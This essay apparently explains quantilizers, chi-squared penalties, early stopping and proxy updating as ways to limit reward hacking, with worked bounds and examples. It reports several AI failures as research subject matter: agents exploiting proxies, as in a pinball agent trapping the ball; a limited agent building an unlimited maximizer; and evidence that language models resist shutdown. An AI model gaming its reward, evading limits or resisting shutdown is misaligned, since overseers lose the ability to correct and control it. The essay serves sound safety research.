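Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that maximize. It needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by their proxy scores and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the base distribution describes human behavior, a quantilizer with q = 1 imitates people, and as q approaches 0, it takes the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

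Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the action's hidden harm, meaning the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and suppose that this is never negative. Adding up over all actions gives

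Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as the average harm under the base distribution is finite.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that human traders would propose causes a crash costing $1 billion. The average hidden harm is then $100,000 per plan. Even if all the harmful plans score in the top 1%, they are only 1% of the plans there, so a 0.01-quantilizer does an expected $10 million of harm. A maximizer causes the crash every time if a harmful plan has the highest score.

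Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee from the same information. If a strategy makes some action t times as likely as the base distribution does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the expected harm would then be t times as large. There is no guarantee for an agent that takes actions no person would ever take. Among strategies that never multiply a probability by more than 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score because it multiplies the probabilities of the top-ranked actions by the full 1/q.

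A smaller q raises scores but weakens the guarantee. In the table, proxy scores under the base distribution are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an ordinary action does 0.01 of hidden harm on average. The guaranteed result is the average score minus the largest possible expected harm.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Limit on expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
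| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 10,000 | about −9,995 |

Choosing among roughly the top 3% of options gives the best guarantee. As the fraction q shrinks further, the upper limit on harm grows in proportion to 1/q, while the score barely rises.

Best-of-n sampling from the base distribution has nearly the same effect as a quantilizer, and *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends it as a simpler method. It makes no action more than n times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most n times that of the base distribution. With n = 100, its average score is 2.51, compared with 2.67 for the 0.01-quantilizer.

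### Where the guarantee fails

The factor of 1/q applies to a single decision. Suppose a human trader makes an aggressive trade on one day in ten, deciding each day independently, and the market crashes only after ten such days in a row. The trader has one chance in ten billion of causing a crash in a given ten-day period. If aggressive trades score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each day trades aggressively every day and is certain to cause a crash. It multiplies the probability of an aggressive trade on each day by ten, and the probability of a crash over the ten days by ten billion.

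Choosing once among complete ten-day plans restores the factor of 10 but reduces the gain. If daily scores are independent and follow the same bell curve, the total score is 17.5 when choosing from the top tenth each day and 5.5 when choosing from the top tenth of complete plans. Choosing daily also keeps the factor of 10 if the harms on different days add up, because the total is then at most 10 times the base total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions with many steps and shows that computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

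The base distribution may contain disasters. If 2% of the plans people would propose are disastrous and score highly, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose only disastrous plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests getting the base distribution by asking a language model trained on human text to write as a good person would when planning the task. The model might instead imitate someone who merely thinks he is good. A smaller q also makes the output more likely to be something no real person would write, such as the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert.

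For some harms, multiplying the risk by 100 is too much. Suppose an ordinary decision has one chance in a billion of causing a permanent catastrophe. A million such decisions carry a total risk of 0.1%, but a 0.01-quantilizer could raise the total to almost 10%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that hidden benefits weaken the guarantee too. Suppose the hidden effects of ordinary actions average −1 but can be as good as +5. If 99% of actions are worth +5, the top 1% could average −595, and a 0.01-quantilizer could do 595 units of harm. The most it could do if hidden effects were never positive is 100. If hidden benefits have no limit, a quantilizer has a guarantee only when it imitates the base distribution exactly.

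Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it on every task and did badly by the true measure. The pinball agent, for example, trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than these maximizers on all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task that meets the theorem's conditions.

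*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a related agent that chooses among states instead of actions. It explores every state, observes the reward in each, and settles in a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose there are 10,000 states with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for ten that are worthless. In those ten, a faulty sensor shows a reward of 1, so a maximizer settles in one of them. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 chooses among about 1,000 states, so it has a 1% chance of settling in a faulty one and an expected true reward of about 0.94.

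### Distance penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues use a penalty that grows as the agent moves away from a base policy, instead of a strict cutoff. They assume the proxy has a correlation r with true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They measure distance by the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each pair of situation and action, they divide how often the new policy produces it by how often the base policy does, subtract 1 and square the result. They then average the squares, weighting each pair by how often the base policy produces it.

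A bound follows in a few steps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a noise term that has a variance of 1 and no correlation with true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average noise by at most √χ². Therefore

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

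Suppose r = 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.6. A policy with χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 has a true gain of at least 0.375. At χ² = 9, true reward could fall by as much as 0.375 despite a proxy gain of 1.5. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that maximizing the proxy minus a suitable penalty maximizes a lower bound on the true improvement. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty.

This bound allows strong optimization only when r is high. A q-quantilizer has a χ² of 1/q − 1. With bell-curve scores, the formula guarantees an improvement from choosing in the top half only if r is above 0.60. That threshold rises to 0.81 for the top tenth and 0.96 for the top hundredth.

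Developers of language models usually penalize KL divergence instead, but KL divergence can stay small even when a rare, extreme error becomes much more likely. Suppose a policy raises the chance of a terrible reply from one in a trillion to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.22, while χ² is 100 million. If the noise has a variance of 1 under the base policy, it could still be as high as a million on that reply, so the new policy's average noise could rise by 10,000.

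It also matters whether the penalty covers an agent's actions or the situations those actions lead to. A driver who turns the wheel slightly more than usual has barely changed their actions but may end up off the road. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in how often the policies reach each situation. Their penalty raised true reward above that of the base policy in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human preferences. In some of these settings, they found it difficult to tune a penalty on actions so that it prevented harm and still allowed much improvement.

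The guarantee requires an estimate of r, which people would have to guess if they could not measure true reward. A correlation measured on a sample of ordinary behaviour may also not reflect the rare errors that a strongly optimized agent would exploit.

### Turning a test into a guarantee

An agent with unlimited power can be catastrophic even after passing a strict test of its values. Cross and colleagues therefore conclude that designers should limit optimization, for instance with quantilizers, instead of relying only on tests before deployment.

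Their test becomes much more useful with such a limit. Suppose human and agent values lie between 0 and 1 and differ by more than α in at most a fraction β of the states, weighted by the base distribution. A q-quantilizer over the same distribution lands in one of those states with a probability of at most β/q. Even if human value is 0 there, the expected human value is at least

expected agent value − α − β/q

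In the earlier example of a line with two thin spikes, α was 0.1 and the spikes covered 0.3% of the line. With q = 0.1, expected human value is at most 0.13 below the agent's own score. The quantilizer almost always picks a position in the top tenth of the line, so expected human value is at least 0.94, compared with 0 for an unlimited optimizer. The quantilizer is even safer when the spikes are narrower.

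Fixing the power k of a Boltzmann optimizer also caps the loss when values lie between 0 and 1, because the optimizer makes no state more than e^k times as likely as it was before optimization. That factor is 2.7 at k = 1 and about 150 at k = 5, but about 5 × 10^21 at k = 50.

### Early stopping

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall during training. They represent each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Let θ be the angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction.

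Training begins by moving the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which raises true reward if θ is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, and each later turn takes it further from the proxy's direction. True reward falls once the policy moves at more than 90° to the true direction. In the worst case, the proxy's direction lies between the step and the true direction, so the angle between the step and the true direction is θ plus the angle between the step and the proxy. True reward therefore cannot fall while this sum is at most 90°, or equivalently while the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy is at least sin θ.

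With θ = 30°, training should stop when its steps are more than 60° away from the proxy's direction. If the proxy and true reward directions both have unit length, a step that raises the proxy by 0.7 per unit of movement raises true reward by at least 0.25. A step that raises the proxy by 0.4 could lower true reward by 0.11. With θ = 80°, training has to stop once a step is more than 10° away from the proxy's direction.

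In small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. A stopping rule that guards against the worst case will sometimes stop an agent that would have kept increasing true reward. Designers also need an upper limit on θ, which is hard to justify if they can't say what true reward is.

### Changing the proxy

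Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider how people could still gain from an agent with an incomplete objective. One way is to forbid the agent to change any feature missing from its objective. If the objective agrees with true utility while those features stay fixed, any increase in the objective also increases true utility.

In the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and content diversity and community well-being start at 7. These levels already use the whole budget of 100, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. An agent that may not change diversity or well-being can do nothing, and utility stays at 16.

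People can do better by keeping this ban and updating the proxy as the world changes. In the first round, they give the agent a proxy containing only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, meaning utility gained per unit of budget. These are revenue, with a sensitivity of 0.5 at a level of 1, and well-being, with a sensitivity of 0.07 at a level of 7. The agent holds the other features fixed and divides the pair's joint budget of 50 by setting both to 5, which raises total utility to 18. In the next round, the proxy contains engagement quality and diversity, and setting both to 5 raises total utility to 20, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly trading off the most and least sensitive features in this way converges to the optimum, given Compactness and smooth functions with diminishing returns.

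Neth objects that this method requires measurements that people lacked to begin with. The designer left community well-being out of the original proxy because it was extremely hard to measure, but the first round adds it to the proxy. Measuring a feature's sensitivity also requires measuring true utility. The agent must hold the remaining features fixed, even though it may be impossible to measure them. Compactness also excludes utility functions with a lower limit.

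Without the ban on changing other features, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee only local improvement, and they must also assume that the agent wastes nothing. An agent that might sacrifice any amount of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue is safe only if people switch it off immediately.

Neth suggests a weaker rule for people who can tell whether things are getting better or worse but not by how much. They let the agent maximize the best proxy they have, stop it when true utility starts to fall, and look for a better proxy. In his example of happiness and beauty, an agent that starts at (2, 2) and maximizes happiness would be stopped at (4, 2), where true utility is 6. If people then have it maximize beauty, they would stop it when true utility reaches its maximum of about 6.64. In general, the rule does not guarantee the optimum or even any improvement, because true utility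 may fall from the start.

Delay makes the rule much less reliable. Suppose people notice the decline in the first stage only after happiness has risen from 4 to 4.2. By then, beauty has fallen from 2 to about 0.7, and true utility from 6 to 4.9. People may also misread the cause, because a natural disaster could lower utility while the agent is helping, or good luck could hide harm the agent is doing. Neth adds that laws or institutions may keep a policy going after people have noticed it is failing.

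### What a permanent limit costs

A limit that prevents an agent from doing much harm also prevents it from doing much good. A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, so if value is never negative, it can achieve at most 1/q times the expected value of ordinary behaviour. If people acting alone would achieve a hundred-billionth of the attainable value on average, a 0.01-quantilizer could raise this to at most a billionth. If value is linear, the ideal loss is still almost total, even though the actual loss may be zero or negative.

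People lose much less from the limit if their values are easy to satisfy. On the satiable curve with k equal to one star, people who made good use of only the Sun would have 63% of the attainable value. They may also lose little from a limit when the proxy contains too little information to support stronger optimization. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, there is no reason to choose among more than about 3,300 replies when the reward model was trained on 600 comparisons.

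*Quantilizers and Generative Models* presents this trade-off as an objection to quantilizers. An agent that stays close to what people do is about as safe and as capable as a person, while a more capable agent is correspondingly more dangerous. A commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with an agent that optimizes without limit. Quantilizers are meant for tasks where the base distribution really is safe and a modest amount of selection is enough.

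### Temporary limits and irreversible choices

People could instead limit an agent until they understood their values better. Meanwhile, it could do work whose results they could undo or stop using. They would postpone choices such as using up stars, launching spacecraft that nobody can recall, or fixing the agent's objective forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results on interaction similarly require that the agent not change the world too quickly for people to react or hinder them from changing its objective.

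Suppose two candidate values are equally likely to be right, value is linear in resources, and resources used for one do nothing for the other. However an agent divides the resources, using them all now secures half the attainable value in expectation. If a thousand years of research could identify the right candidate, waiting would secure nearly all of it, because by Ord's figures the delay puts only 0.00002% of the galaxies out of reach. This is consistent with Bostrom's view that safety matters more than speed.

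The chance of extinction during the wait matters much more. If acting now would end that risk, a thousand-year wait is worthwhile in this example only if the risk stays below about 6.7% per century. At 20% per century, humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving a thousand years, but a wait of up to three centuries would still be better than acting now. A limited agent could also lower the risk, for instance by helping to prevent pandemics, and so make a longer wait worthwhile.

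Someone who cares only about people alive today has a stronger objection to waiting, because those people would miss nearly everything the agent could provide if the wait were long. If Armstrong is right that human values are fuzzy, research may never identify a single correct candidate. Waiting would then help only if people used the time to make a choice they would not later regret.

### Competition and resistance to correction

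Developers who limit their agents may lose to competitors who don't. A quantilizer that chooses from the best thousandth of actions has to sample about a thousand for each decision. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that developers would probably do better to use that computing power for a larger model. A limit on one agent also doesn't cap the harm from others. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of respecting a limit, the chance that all ten would respect it is about 35%.

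It is also unclear how to train an agent to obey such a limit. A reply in Forethought's newsletter calls training quantilizers an open problem and compares them with risk-averse AI systems, whose utility has diminishing returns. Such a system would still maximize expected utility, but it would often prefer a modest guaranteed gain to a gamble on taking control.

An agent might also stay within its limit by building another agent without one. MIRI notes that a satisficer, which accepts any sufficiently good result, could build a maximizer because maximizers are very effective at producing good results. A quantilizer is less likely to do so if handing decisions to a maximizer is very rare in its base distribution. That protection weakens if people begin to delegate important decisions to powerful AI systems, because delegation then becomes ordinary behaviour.

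Temporary limits, early stopping and changes of proxy all require an agent that accepts correction. Dai made the same point about fuzzy objectives. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is easier to build AI systems that let people switch them off than to find the best proxy for every state of the world.
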